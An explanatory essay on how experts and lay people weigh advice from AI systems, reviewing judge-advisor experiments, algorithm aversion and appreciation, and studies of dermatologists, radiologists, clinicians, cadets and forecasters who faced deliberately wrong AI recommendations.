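# How blanket expert distrust of AI advice can turn into uncritical acceptance

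## How people take advice, and how it is measured

Some specialists in medicine, engineering and many other fields now give little weight to advice from AI systems, whatever it says. Their distrust is based on where the advice comes from, so the protection it seems to offer against a system's mistakes might disappear all at once if the system builds a good enough record. Experts who never got used to checking the system's reasoning would then have no defense against a wrong argument that sounds right.

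A hypothetical hospital pharmacist uses software that reviews each prescription and recommends a dose, with a paragraph of reasons. For six years she closes the window without reading the reasons and works out the dose herself. Then an audit finds that the software was right in nearly every case where the two disagreed. Within a month she is entering its doses unchanged, still without reading the reasons. Before the audit she showed *blanket discounting*, which means giving an adviser's advice low weight whether the particular advice is right or wrong. Afterwards she showed *wholesale acceptance*, which means following nearly all advice from a source without examining it.

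### The advice-taking experiment

Much of what psychologists know about how far people follow advice comes from one experimental design, the judge–advisor system. A person (the judge) answers a question with a number, sees an advisor's number, and then answers again. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this design with 202 people who guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. After their first guess, everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound from the correct answer. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged those guesses.

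The usual measure of the result is the *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 149, she has moved 6 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so her weight on the advice is 6/20 = 0.30. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 143 and 1 if she had switched to 163. In the experiment, people who thought the advice came from other people gave it an average weight of 0.30, and people who thought it came from an algorithm gave it 0.45. Both groups saw the same number, so the label made the difference. This is a small-scale example of *source-based judgment*, which means accepting or rejecting advice because of who or what gave it.

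A judge who has no reason to think the adviser is better or worse than she is generally does best by giving the advice a weight of 0.5, because averaging two independent guesses of equal quality cancels some of the error in each. A better adviser should get more weight. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is the judge's error variance (her average squared error) divided by the sum of the judge's and the adviser's error variances. For an adviser whose typical error is half the size of the judge's, the best weight is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8.

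People usually give advice even less weight than 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, with signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower. Most of the advisers were human. Because people underweight advice in general, a low weight on AI advice is by itself poor evidence of any special distrust of machines.

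In that meta-analysis, the adviser's description had the largest effect on how much weight judges gave the advice. Judges moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested a low-quality adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a good one. When the researchers tested several features of the experiments together, only the description had an independent effect, though they left out the advice's actual accuracy because they could code it for just 35% of the results. Judges had good reason to rely on the description, because the advice in these experiments is a number, usually given without reasons, and the description is most of what they have to go on. Because the reasons are usually missing, these experiments cannot directly show how people handle a *fluent wrong argument*, meaning a false conclusion supported by confident, well-worded and plausible reasoning.

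Averages can also hide how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that someone who ignores advice seven times in ten and adopts it outright the other three has an average weight of 0.3 without ever having compromised. Similarly, if half of a department goes from 0 to 1 while the other half stays at 0, the department's average rises to 0.5, as it would if everyone had moved halfway. Researchers also typically record a judge who moves *away* from the advice as a zero, so active distrust and indifference look the same in the data.

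When researchers look past the averages, they find that compromise is common. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 judgments from 49 experiments and found that people most often landed somewhere between their own answer and the advice, and fairly seldom adopted the advice whole. Results varied a lot between experiments, and in some of them people declined advice more often than they compromised with it. Love and colleagues had 89 people judge the mix of orange and blue in a long series of displays. Participants had a machine adviser and saw the true answer after each display, and a simple averaging rule best described most of them. Neither result supports the idea that people jump from ignoring an adviser to obeying it. But the 89 were students and online workers with no history of distrusting the machine, and they could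 choose an estimate between their own and the machine's, while many professional decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient, don't allow that kind of compromise.

### Trust, reliance and their errors

*Trust* is a person's belief or feeling that an adviser is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is how often the person follows the advice, or how far it moves her answer. Researchers don't always use the terms this way. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance, and Love and colleagues treat the shift towards advice as a measure of trust.

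The distinction between trust and reliance is worth keeping because the two don't always match. In the interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated human teaching staff as more credible than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, partly because of the social barriers to asking staff. The pharmacist, too, might start following the software because the hospital now requires a written justification for every override, even though she trusts it no more than before. Her increased reliance would not be evidence that her distrust had collapsed.

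In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect AI advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct AI advice. Irlenbusch defines over-reliance as following a system despite having evidence that it is unreliable, and under-reliance as rejecting a useful system despite having credible evidence that it performs well. If an adviser with an excellent record errs once, someone who follows that advice has over-relied by the first definition but may have acted reasonably by Irlenbusch's. Much of the argument over deference to AI is about which of these judgments matters.

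Raees and Papangelis want people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. To measure this, experimenters need each person's answer from before the advice arrived, and they need to look at the cases where person and system disagreed. They count how often people switched when they began wrong and the system was right, and how often they held firm when they began right and the system was wrong. Someone who discounts all advice almost never switches and almost always holds firm, while someone who accepts all advice does the reverse. Doing well on both measures takes *selective discounting*, which means rejecting wrong advice more often than right advice from the same adviser. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used lay people or crowd workers, so researchers have mostly applied these measures to people other than experts.

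*Algorithm aversion* is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that is at least as accurate, especially after seeing the algorithm err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) illustrates it with a driver who shrugs off his own bad choice of route but loses confidence in a GPS that makes the same mistake. *Algorithm appreciation* is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Logg and colleagues found it among lay people, but forecasting professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did.

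Neither aversion to AI advice nor appreciation of it is a fixed trait. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (a standardised difference of −0.21) that has nearly disappeared in the most recent years. Another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, found appreciation when people think AI is more capable than humans and see no need for a personal approach, and aversion otherwise, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. An expert who discounts everything an AI system recommends is therefore not typical of the public, and consumer averages are a poor guide to how she will behave.

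### Judging the source and judging the content

Cognitive scientists have terms for what the pharmacist leaves out. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. Some assess the source of a claim, which helps people decide whom to believe, and others assess its content, which helps them decide what to believe. People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust each other. For example, they can walk through a crowded street without fear of collision because everyone pays some attention to where others are going.

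People who are vigilant towards a source judge its competence and good will, both of which depend on the subject and the circumstances. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Making such fine distinctions takes effort, and people commonly rely on an overall impression instead. The pharmacist's early view that the software is no good and her later view that it is reliable are both overall impressions. Her *track record* for the software, meaning the successes and errors she has seen or heard about, led her to replace the first impression with the second without making finer distinctions.

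Vigilance towards content, by contrast, begins when understanding a statement brings related beliefs to mind, which may reveal a contradiction. Suppose the software recommends 40 milligrams where the pharmacist expected 20. According to Sperber and colleagues, what happens next depends partly on her opinion of the source. If she thinks the software is unreliable, she can reject the advice. If she thinks it is authoritative and is unsure of her own figure, she corrects her figure. If she is confident of both, she has to revise her opinion of one, and will probably have to stop and think about which.

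Sperber and colleagues' account shows how a sudden change of this sort could happen, though they were not writing about such changes. The clash between 40 and 20 is the same before and after the audit, but she first takes it as evidence against the software and later as evidence against her own figure. Noticing that something is off ought to be an expert's main defence, but it gives little protection if her opinion of the source always decides which figure she believes.

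She could also decide by reading the paragraph of reasons and testing them against what she knows about the drug and the patient. This would be *content-based judgment*, accepting or rejecting advice after examining the claim and the reasons for it. Sperber and colleagues take up the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that someone who presents an argument expects the audience to be persuaded by the premises, without having to trust the speaker. By skipping the reasons, she treats an argument as if it were bare testimony, whether she accepts the dose or rejects it.

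*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) goes further and argues that people should judge AI output by its content, because AI lacks the reputation and interests that help them judge a human source, and its surface presentation is engineered. That seems too strong for software with a fixed job and an audited record, since a record of right answers is a real fact about a source. The paper is more persuasive in its claim that people fall back on judging the source when the content exceeds their competence. Experts, more or less by definition, reach that point later than other people.

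A little evidence suggests that the two kinds of judgment operate separately. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), people read health dialogues written by an AI system, and their guesses about whether an AI was involved did not correlate with how credible they found the text. A missing correlation is weak support for separate mechanisms, and these readers had no track record to consult.

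Whether or not they are separate, source-based and content-based judgment can produce the same behaviour for a long time. Suppose a second pharmacist always reads the reasons, and the software starts out poor, so that nine in ten of its departures from the standard dose are mistakes. The first pharmacist dismisses every departure and the second dismisses nine in ten, so they look similarly sceptical to their manager. Then an upgrade makes 98 of every 100 departures correct. The first pharmacist, now convinced, accepts all 100, and the second, if she reads perfectly, accepts 98. If the errors fall at random, a run of 34 departures has about a one in two chance of containing none (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.5), and over a run without errors the two pharmacists behave identically.

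Even when the system makes an error, the difference becomes visible only with *ground-truth feedback*, when someone tells the pharmacists the correct answer after they have decided. Raees and Papangelis similarly note that high agreement with an accurate system does not show whether a person distinguished right advice from wrong or merely complied. To find out, a researcher has to look at the cases where the system is wrong, and there are very few of these when the system is good.

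## Do experts discount all AI advice, or only the bad advice?

Researchers can make up for the shortage of errors by having the system give wrong advice in a fixed number of cases. They record every decision and calculate how often an expert accepts correct advice and how often she accepts incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls these correct adherence and detrimental adherence, and measures each on its own set of trials.

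Blanket discounting shows up as two low and roughly equal rates, and selective discounting as a clear gap between them. The gap shows how well the expert tells right advice from wrong, and the height of the rates shows how willing she is to accept advice at all. A single figure for overall acceptance mixes the two up. Suppose two experts each receive 100 recommendations that contradict their own first answers, and 60 of these are right:

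| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 18 of 60 (30%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 of 40 (30%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| Gap | 0 points | 50 points |
| All advice accepted | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The two experts look equally sceptical if you see only the bottom row. Expert A could have got her results by accepting three recommendations in ten at random. Expert B rejects half of the good advice, which may be a serious fault, but she also rejects all of the bad advice.

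All 100 recommendations in the example contradict the expert, because including cases where they agree can make an expert seem good at judging advice she has ignored. Suppose she answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time without looking at the advice. If her errors are unrelated to the system's, her answers will match its advice in 80% of the cases where it is right and 20% of the cases where it is wrong, so she will appear to be telling good advice from bad.

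An expert's acceptance rates for right and wrong advice come from different cases. When a yes-or-no recommendation contradicts her, exactly one of them is right, so she can accept right advice only in cases she misjudged and wrong advice only in cases she got right. People often feel less sure when they are wrong. Suppose an expert gives way whenever she feels unsure, and she feels unsure about half of her errors and a fifth of her correct answers. She will accept 50% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice without reading any of the reasons. Selective discounting therefore does not prove that experts judge advice by its content.

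### Seventy national security professionals

Logg and colleagues found that forecasting professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did. They compared 70 professionals working in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors, with 301 members of the public. Everyone followed the usual judge–advisor steps on four questions, three of them forecasts, with one piece of advice for each. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm. Others read that the advice on the forecasts came from people in a forecasting tournament and the advice on the remaining question came from another person.

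| Question | Advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the person in the photograph weigh? | 163 pounds | 164 pounds | (not a forecast) |
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016? | 20% | No: 76,230 | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
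| Will the UK invoke Article 50, which starts its exit from the EU, before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, in March | 0.42 |

The *Brier score* measures the error of a probability forecast. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the truth (1 if the outcome happened, 0 if it did not). For a yes-or-no event, a perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.50, and a forecast that gives the wrong outcome a probability of 100% scores 2.

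The professionals gave advice much less weight than the public did (a standardised difference of 0.60). Logg and colleagues chart the weights for each task but don't give the averages, though they say the professionals fell below the 30% that is usual in such experiments. The public gave advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals heavily discounted it under either label. This difference in the label's effect was statistically significant but small. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice had a human label, but the public forecast better when it had the algorithm label. Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting the advice made the professionals less accurate.

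This looks like blanket discounting, but it was not specific to AI. People who discount a forecasting tournament as heavily as an algorithm may think they know better than any adviser. Logg and colleagues mention a similar result from law, where experienced attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did. The reason for the discounting affects the risk of sudden acceptance. An audit proving that the software is good might change the mind of a pharmacist who thought it was bad. It would do less for one who discounts advice because she thinks highly of her own judgment, since she would also need evidence of her own mistakes.

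The experiment also doesn't provide enough data to calculate the two rates, because everyone received the same single piece of advice on each question, and only the advice on cyber sanctions turned out badly. A professional who first put the chance of sanctions at 40% and kept that estimate scored 0.72. Adopting the advice would have given her a worse score of 1.55, so discounting it was not a mistake. But one question can't show whether she ignored the advice because she knew something about sanctions or because she ignored all advice.

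The evidence about accuracy is thin for the same reason. The three forecasts offered as advice have an average Brier score of 0.68, so a person who adopted all of them would have done worse than one who answered 50% every time. The public could still gain from the advice where their own first forecasts were far off, as they may have been on Tesla. But the averages depend heavily on three events, one of which happened two days before the deadline. The 12% forecast was not necessarily foolish either, since events with a 12% chance happen about one time in eight.

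### Dermatologists who hardly moved

A better test needs many cases and some deliberate errors. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues showed 24 skin lesions to 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. The dermatologists rated each lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw an AI system's rating, and could then revise their own. They knew that the system was about 80% accurate, but not that the researchers had chosen five lesions for it to get wrong. They learned which recommendations were right only at the end, so they couldn't judge the system by its record on earlier cases.

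In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was initially wrong and the system was right, and the dermatologist switched to a correct answer in 139 of them (10.0%). In 569 cases the dermatologist was initially right and the system was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the correct answer in 487 of them (85.6%). Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the same data by calculating each dermatologist's rates and then averaging them, which gives 10.0% and 85.1%. The switching and keeping rates come from separate sets of cases, so they cannot be added or averaged into a single score.

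A dermatologist who ignored the system completely would have kept every correct answer, so keeping 85% of them doesn't show vigilance. These specialists switched to right advice 10.0% of the time, but gave up a correct answer 14.4% of the time when the advice was wrong. On the face of it, they did slightly worse than if they had discounted all the advice.

Part of this comes from the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was on the right side of the scale and outside the middle band from 41 to 60. If a dermatologist marks a malignant lesion at 30 and the system marks it at 80, she has to move to 61 to be counted as correct, which takes a weight on advice of 0.62. If she marks it at 70 and the system wrongly marks it at 20, she loses her correct answer by moving to 60, which takes a weight of only 0.2. The system's errors also happened to fall on harder lesions.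 The dermatologists' first answers were correct in 51% of the cases the system got wrong and 67% of the cases it got right. So the figures do not show that dermatologists prefer bad advice.

The weight on advice avoids the problem with the middle band. It averaged about 0.1 for both right and wrong advice, and was only very slightly higher for right advice. That is as close to blanket discounting as any result discussed here. The discounting also hurt the dermatologists' accuracy. They finished with 65% of their answers correct, but would have got 79% by copying the system throughout.

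Dermatologists who reported more trust in the system accepted more of both its right and its wrong advice, while those with more experience accepted a little less of both. The two acceptance rates moved together, as one would expect if the dermatologists were mainly deciding how much to believe the system. If trust had helped them choose which recommendations to follow, the rates should have moved apart. These are correlations, and trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how much weight they gave the advice, so other things clearly mattered.

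Liu found a stronger version of this pattern among 244 non-experts who matched paintings to art periods. They switched to correct advice in 31% of cases and kept a correct answer despite wrong advice in 67%. Those who did better when the system was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). This link was weaker among the dermatologists.

Dermatologists do not always behave this way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, an earlier survey on melanoma images, they changed their answer in 46% of the cases where they had been wrong and the classifier right. The evidence on radiologists is also mixed. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices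 were more easily misled. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), radiologists move their estimates towards an AI system's predictions, but not far enough given how often the system is more accurate than they are.

Other radiologists show hardly any resistance to AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Very experienced readers rated 82% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience gave some protection, but even the very experienced readers did not discount all AI advice.

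### Experts who respond to what the advice is

Research on investment experts more directly challenges the idea that experts distrust all AI advice. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, by Basu, Dennis and colleagues, combined two randomised experiments with a field study and interviews in financial technology. When an AI system recommended against an investment, the experts' evaluations moved towards its advice. When it recommended investing, its advice had no significant effect. Human advice did not produce this asymmetry, so a simple fear of losing money cannot explain it.

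The experts thought that AI could handle explicit knowledge, which people can write down as criteria, but were less confident that it could handle tacit knowledge, which experienced people have but struggle to put into words. An investment can fail on the explicit criteria alone, so they thought AI could correctly recommend against it. A good investment has to pass on both kinds of knowledge, so when AI recommended investing, the experts examined the tacit side themselves.

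These experts did not give all AI advice the same low weight. But the weight they gave it depended on whether it was for or against investing, and Basu and colleagues' finding does not establish that the experts accepted right recommendations more often than wrong ones. As with the rule about when to trust Joan on Japanese prints, they were still judging advice by its source, though with a more detailed picture of that source. Under their rule, a mistaken recommendation against investing would probably get less scrutiny than a mistaken recommendation to invest.

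Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also studied how people judge the source of advice, using 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. A note described the adviser either as extensively tested for the task or as still undergoing testing.

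On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, yet they switched about as often with an AI adviser (6.5% of trials) as with a human one (6.1%). The note about testing made more difference, with cadets switching in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The note made almost no difference in a comparison group of 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

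So the cadets did not reject advice simply because it came from an AI. Paying attention to testing is sensible in general, but it could not help them here because the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct. Selective discounting would mean rejecting wrong recommendations in particular, and it is less clear whether the cadets did this. In the easier rounds, where careful checking could reveal the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%. But the cadets switched only about half as often as the public overall, so general caution could account for most of that difference.

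Knowing how often experts reject correct AI advice would help answer this question. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%, but those are shares of all the easier AI trials, not just those with correct advice. The cadets' total is 516 trials, close to what 236 people would produce over all five easier rounds if four in nine came with AI advice, as the design implies (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). The total therefore seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was already right counts as having rejected good advice. The 44.4% cannot be read as a rate of algorithm aversion.

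*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) comes closer to testing whether professionals notice bad advice. The researchers gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Ten recommendations were right and eleven were deliberately wrong. The clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust before learning whether it was correct.

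The clinicians trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Since they had already received feedback on earlier patients, the system's record could have influenced their ratings. But average trust dropped even at the first wrong recommendation, which came after four right ones, when all the feedback had been favourable. In one of the two sets of patients, it fell from 5.4 to 3.6. The clinicians seem to have noticed a problem with the recommendation itself, though the patients also differed, and some of the drop may reflect a harder case. In an exploratory analysis, clinicians with more than ten years' experience distinguished more sharply between right and wrong recommendations.

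Noticing that advice was bad often did not lead the clinicians to reject it. They accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half, and rejected only 112 of the 680 right ones. Choudhury and colleagues counted some unrecorded decisions as rejections. Without these, the clinicians accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones. They were selective in what they trusted and, to a lesser degree, in what they accepted, but they were far from sceptical. The sample was small and came from an online panel that did not verify credentials, and the planted errors may have been easier to spot than the errors of a real system.

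Physicians using a language model with citations were better at rejecting wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians adopted the model's correct answer in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 64.6% of cases where the model was wrong. They were more likely to correct an error when they judged that the citations supported the model's answer, which suggests that they were weighing the evidence for particular claims.

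### How far the word "blanket" fits

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) has the largest pool of data, combining ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Some were dermatologists or experienced colonoscopy specialists, and others judged things like hotel reviews or faked videos. When the AI system contradicted them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These tendencies appeared in every dataset.

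Berger and colleagues also worked out what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI system's advice, settled each disagreement. That person would side with the system in 71% of the cases where it was right, about twice the rate at which people changed their own minds. The system's correct answers were evidently plausible enough for a human to reach, but people were reluctant to give up an answer they had already chosen.

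| Study | Who took part | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 10% | 14% | −4 points |
| Berger and colleagues | 1,229 people, some of them specialists | 34% | 20% | 14 points |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | 46 physicians | 64% | 35% | 29 points |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 68 nurses and physicians | 84% | 50% | 34 points |

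The first three rows include only disagreements. The clinicians in the last row gave no first answer, so their figures also include cases where they would have agreed with the system anyway. This probably makes the clinicians look more discerning than they were.

"Blanket" is too strong a word for how experts in general treat AI advice. Strictly, it describes only the dermatologists in the first row, and the scoring makes even that case less clear. It may also describe the national security professionals, but we can't tell from one piece of advice per question. The other groups in the table accepted right advice more often than wrong, and the investment experts and cadets varied their response with the kind of advice or the quality of the adviser.

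The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that experts have a modest ability to tell right advice from wrong, and that when they rarely accept wrong advice, it is often in good part because they are reluctant to accept any. Berger and colleagues separate this ability from this reluctance using signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well a person can tell two things apart from how much evidence she demands before acting. They conclude that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong and also rely on advice too little overall.

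The same theory roughly predicts what would happen if an expert became much more willing to accept advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong. In the simplest version of the model, she accepts any recommendation that seems believable enough to pass her threshold. Believability follows a bell curve for both right and wrong recommendations, with the same spread but a somewhat higher average for right ones. Acceptance rates of 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice imply that the two averages are 0.43 standard deviations apart. If she lowers her threshold until she accepts 90% of right advice, she will also accept about 80% of wrong advice. With the physicians' rates, she would accept about 71% of wrong advice, and with the nurses' and physicians' rates in the vignette study, about 62%. These estimates assume that her discernment stays the same, but an expert who starts to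 take a system seriously might also start to read its reasons.

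## How errors and runs of correct advice change reliance

An expert can become more or less willing to accept a system's advice as she sees it succeed or fail. She has more chances to notice that she is checking less than she used to if the change is gradual than if it happens all at once.

### After people see an algorithm err

Much of the research on this question responds to an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which 361 people at a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. For each past student, they read eight facts, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates on a mix of grades, respect and career success. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

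The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group went straight to the main task. The other three first worked through 15 students with the correct answers shown, and saw their own predictions, the model's predictions or both. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth. They could not switch partway through the ten. *An example data analysis*, by Collins, gives the number who chose the model in each group, and the other columns come from the original paper.

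| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | How often they thought the model was within 5 percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59 of 91 (65%) | 3.04 | 47% |
| Their own predictions | 57 of 90 (63%) | 3.17 | 48% |
| The model's predictions | 23 of 90 (26%) | 2.49 | 28% |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 2.63 | 37% |

People who had seen the model's forecasts mostly avoided it, although it forecast better than they did. In the paid round, its predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' own were off by 27. Four further studies gave similar results. In two of them, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were about twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Even these people chose it less often than people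 who had never seen it perform, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

The model's earnings suggest that people who saw its errors still overestimated its accuracy, but by less than people who had not seen it perform. The model would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means it came within 5 percentiles about 18% of the time. People who had not seen it perform guessed 47% or 48%, and those who had seen it guessed 28% or 37%.

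People who had seen both sets of results were much less realistic about themselves than about the model. Their own predictions hit the target about 14% of the time, but they estimated 32%. They gave the model a higher rate, 37%, yet 69 of these 90 people bet on themselves, so reliance fell further than trust did. More generally, Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human.

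One possible reason is that people think an algorithm's errors are permanent. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), suggests that if people assume an algorithm follows a simple fixed rule, they take an error as proof that the rule is bad, whereas they think a human who makes a mistake can still improve. She also doubts that "aversion" is the right word, since people may just believe their own way of weighing the evidence is better.

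Another explanation comes from later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, they found that people will accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones, so they prefer human forecasters, whose accuracy varies more. This does not fit easily with the 2015 results, in which people thought the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect prediction but still avoided it after seeing it err.

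These experiments tested how people respond to an algorithm with a mediocre record. None included an algorithm that was nearly always right, which Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use. Their example is the statistician Nate Silver. A *Washington Post* writer scorned his election model before the 2012 US presidential election, but it was widely praised after it predicted all 50 states correctly. The researchers doubted that people would be as enthusiastic about algorithms with visible flaws. The episode resembles the pharmacist's conversion after the audit, but it is an anecdote about public opinion, and many of the 50 states were easy to predict.

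### When people can choose again each time

Most people who use a system at work decide repeatedly whether to follow it, so a single binding choice may be a poor guide to how they behave. Lin, in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, tested the 2015 explanation on 221,000 insulin dosing decisions by people with diabetes and found the opposite pattern. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this drop was smaller than the rise in use after a mistake of their own. If the patient and the algorithm made equally many mistakes, use of the algorithm would tend to rise.

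In a laboratory experiment, the same researchers traced the disagreement to the number of choices. People who made a single decision penalized an algorithm's errors more than a person's, as in the 2015 studies, while people who decided repeatedly did the reverse. Perhaps people treat a single choice as a judgment of who is better, but are more willing to give the algorithm another try when they will choose again. The insulin data are hard to dismiss because they come from real decisions with consequences for patients' health, but these patients were managing their own condition and had no professional standing to protect.

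In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) tracked how reliance changed over 40 rounds. They asked 143 students to predict whether the price of an invented share would rise or fall, for 50 cents per correct answer. In each round, a student could make the prediction or leave it to a computer. The price depended on four published factors and a large element of chance. The computer made the best possible use of the published factors, so it was right 70% of the time. Students who went by intuition were right about half the time. The researchers told the students the computer's success rate and checked that they understood it.

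Although the students all knew the computer was better than guessing, they chose it in only 25% of decisions in the first five rounds. The share rose to 42% in rounds 6 to 10 and reached 51% in the last five of the 40 rounds, with almost no growth after round 20.

Some of this slowness is understandable, because luck can hide the difference between 70% and 50% accuracy for many rounds. Someone who guesses at random has about a 36% chance of doing at least as well as the computer over five rounds, and still about a one in eight chance over 20. But the students already knew how accurate the computer was and had to learn how poor their own predictions were, so Filiz and colleagues interpret the change as a fall in overconfidence. An expert who discounts AI advice because she is confident in her own judgment may likewise need to see her record next to the system's.

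People may also need practice to tell a good algorithm from a bad one. In a financial forecasting experiment, Tse, Hanaki and Mao found no significant difference in how much participants relied on high-performing and low-performing algorithms when there was no practice stage.

Reliance does not always grow with experience. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), students played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors for money against other students. In the main part of the experiment, a learning algorithm helped 88 players by looking for patterns in their opponent's moves. Each player picked a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept the first choice or switched. When the recommendation differed from their first choice, players rejected it 49% of the time in the first half of the game and 51% in the second.

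Although the average stayed steady, individual players changed in different directions. Players tended to reject the algorithm's advice less often after the first five rounds if it would have won more of those rounds (a correlation of −0.29). Errors in the first five rounds had a weaker correlation with later rejection (0.14, not statistically significant), but errors over the first 25 rounds had a correlation of 0.30 with rejection in the rest of the game. Both kinds of experience mattered, so this experiment supports neither a pure aversion to algorithms nor a pure appreciation of them.

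The early successes were a weak basis for judging the algorithm. Following its advice every time would have raised a player's chance of winning a round from about 31% to 35%, a difference too small to detect in five rounds. Players who came to rely on the algorithm after a good start were therefore responding mostly to luck. However, the algorithm may have done better against predictable opponents, in which case a good start was some evidence that its advice was useful.

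Gill and colleagues also looked at how each round affected the next. The table shows how often players rejected advice that contradicted their first choice, depending on what they had done in the previous round and how it turned out.

| Previous round | Won | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 16% | 28% | 37% |
| Rejected the advice | 79% | 79% | 58% |

When players had followed the advice, they responded sensibly, and the worse the result, the more likely they were to reject the next recommendation. When they had rejected the advice, they treated a draw like a win, and most rejected the advice again even after a loss. Gill and colleagues think people judged the algorithm more strictly than they judged themselves.

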